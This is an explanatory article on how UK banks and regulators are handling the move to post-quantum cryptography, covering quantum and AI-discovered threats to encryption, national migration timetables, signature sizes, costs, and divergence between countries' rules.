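Experts disagree widely about when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. A 2024 survey of 32 specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, put the average chance of this happening within ten years at 19% to 34%, depending on how one interprets their answers.

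### Copied data and forged signatures

An attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it once there is a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, has warned that adversaries are already copying data for this purpose.

If a bank finishes replacing its encryption in 2033 and some of its customers' data must stay confidential for ten years, that data is safe only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before 2043. If one appears in 2038, an attacker could use it to read data copied between 2028 and 2033 that should still be secret. The bank's new encryption would not protect those copies. An expired card number would be worthless by then, but medical details from a life insurance application could still do harm.

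Quantum computers could also be used to forge digital signatures. The owner of a machine built in 2038 could sign new payment instructions in a bank's name, or a malicious software update that the bank's computers would accept as genuine. The owner couldn't redirect a payment that settled in 2026, but could forge a loan contract dated that year. Courts might then doubt genuine contracts from 2026, since a valid signature would no longer prove that a contract was authentic. Banks can prevent this by adding quantum-resistant signatures to important records before the current kind fails, but that is impractical if they don't know where all the records are.

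According to the Bank of England record, a loss of confidence in contracts, transactions and long-lived records could threaten financial stability, particularly if it affected a systemic firm or a shared supplier. A payment system that could not distinguish real instructions from forged ones might have to stop processing all of them.

### What AI has found so far

The replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

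On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which it found with unreleased Claude models. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against today's standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical. The attack is important because of how the computation it requires grows as keys get larger.

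An invented example shows how an attack can be a theoretical advance but have no practical use. At a key size of 256, an old attack might take 2²⁵⁶ steps and a new one 2⁶⁴⁰. At a key size of 4,096, the old attack might take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one only 2¹⁴⁴⁰. Neither attack is practical at either size, but the new one means that larger keys add less security than cryptographers had thought. The reviewers expect the attack to improve but do not know whether that will make the real standards easier to break. They also note that Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure that the standards use.

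The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it had reviewed Anthropic's results and remained confident in them (NIST, 2026).

The weaknesses that alarmed the US government are unrelated to the lattice papers. In a joint statement with two other agencies on 2 December, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards are not affected. Neither the companies nor the government named the vulnerable methods or disclosed how serious the damage is (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

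*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses, including a report from the security writer Bruce Schneier that a source had told him P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it is faster than its designers intended. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break but would still take that computer 40,000 years, while one that took 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks.

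Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. The agency would be unlikely to do so if RSA were completely broken, but this is only an inference, and the advice is mainly for classified and military systems.

If an ordinary computer can exploit any of these weaknesses, banks can no longer plan around the arrival of a quantum computer.

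### The timetable

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to find out where they use vulnerable cryptography and make a migration plan by the end of 2028, then move high-priority activities by the end of 2031 and everything else by the end of 2035. The FPC wants the firms with the greatest systemic impact to be ahead of these dates, but it set no earlier deadline for them.

| | Most important systems | Everything else |
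|---|---|---|
| UK organisations | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
| US government | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Before the rest of their systems | First half of 2027 |

Soghoian reports that NIST, the US standards agency, plans to speed up its timetable for withdrawing the old methods. In October it had planned to disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

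British regulators are urging firms to act sooner but have not changed the dates. On 2 December the Bank of England told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reports that the Bank raised the subject at the first meeting of its new Systemic Resilience Council. Regulators have also asked banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans in case current encryption proves weak, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

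### Why it takes years

A large bank uses public-key cryptography in its app, cash machines, payment links, staff logins and software updates. Much of it is built into other companies' products, so the bank must find it and then wait for the suppliers to replace it. Some older equipment cannot run the new quantum-resistant methods.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger than current ones. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest standard version of ML-DSA is 2,420. A payment network that handles 100 million signed messages a day would have to carry 242 gigabytes of signatures instead of 6.4. A modern data centre can handle that, but an old program that reserves 100 bytes for a signature would reject every message signed with ML-DSA until someone rewrote the program.

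Both ends of a connection must also support the new method. If a payment system has 40 member banks and 39 are ready, it must keep accepting the old signatures or cut off the last bank. As long as it accepts the old signatures, an attacker who can forge them can still get in.

### When countries choose different rules

The FPC noted that national expectations are diverging on timing, technology and how to carry out the change. For example, German and French authorities recommend hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA does not require them for the systems it oversees. South Korea has chosen its own algorithms.

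A London bank with branches in several countries may therefore have to run several systems at once and test each against the others. Two banks could each follow their own country's rules and still be unable to exchange a secure message. If one country bans the old methods in 2030 and another keeps them until 2035, their banks need a common replacement by 2030. The FPC supports work by the Bank, the G7 Cyber Expert Group and other international bodies to keep systems compatible.

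Some variety is useful, however. If every country used the same lattice method and an AI model found a practical attack on it, every bank would be vulnerable at once. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants standards bodies to approve more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It also recommends hybrids, and systems that let a bank replace one method quickly without rebuilding the rest.

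### Is it worth paying for now?

Boston Consulting Group estimates that the upgrade will cost British banks $625 million to $1.2 billion, according to 中财网, a Chinese financial news site. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of what the major UK banks returned to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026. Skilled staff are harder to find than the money. The same site reports that HSBC has told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year strengthening cyber defences, so other projects will have to wait.

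The case for migrating slowly is that a code-breaking quantum computer may be decades away, while criminals are exploiting ordinary software flaws today. A bank that moves early might also choose an encryption method that later proves weak. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost much more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He cites Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who called the change a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

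These are good reasons to avoid replacing everything in a hurry, but not to delay the start. Finding the vulnerable systems is useful whichever method is adopted, and a bank can save money by requiring that any equipment it buys anyway supports the new standards. It should first change how it agrees keys for data that must stay secret for many years, because every year of delay gives attackers more encrypted data to copy and decrypt later. Most signatures can wait a little longer if the only threat is a future quantum computer, but the undisclosed AI findings make that assumption riskier than it was when the FPC met.
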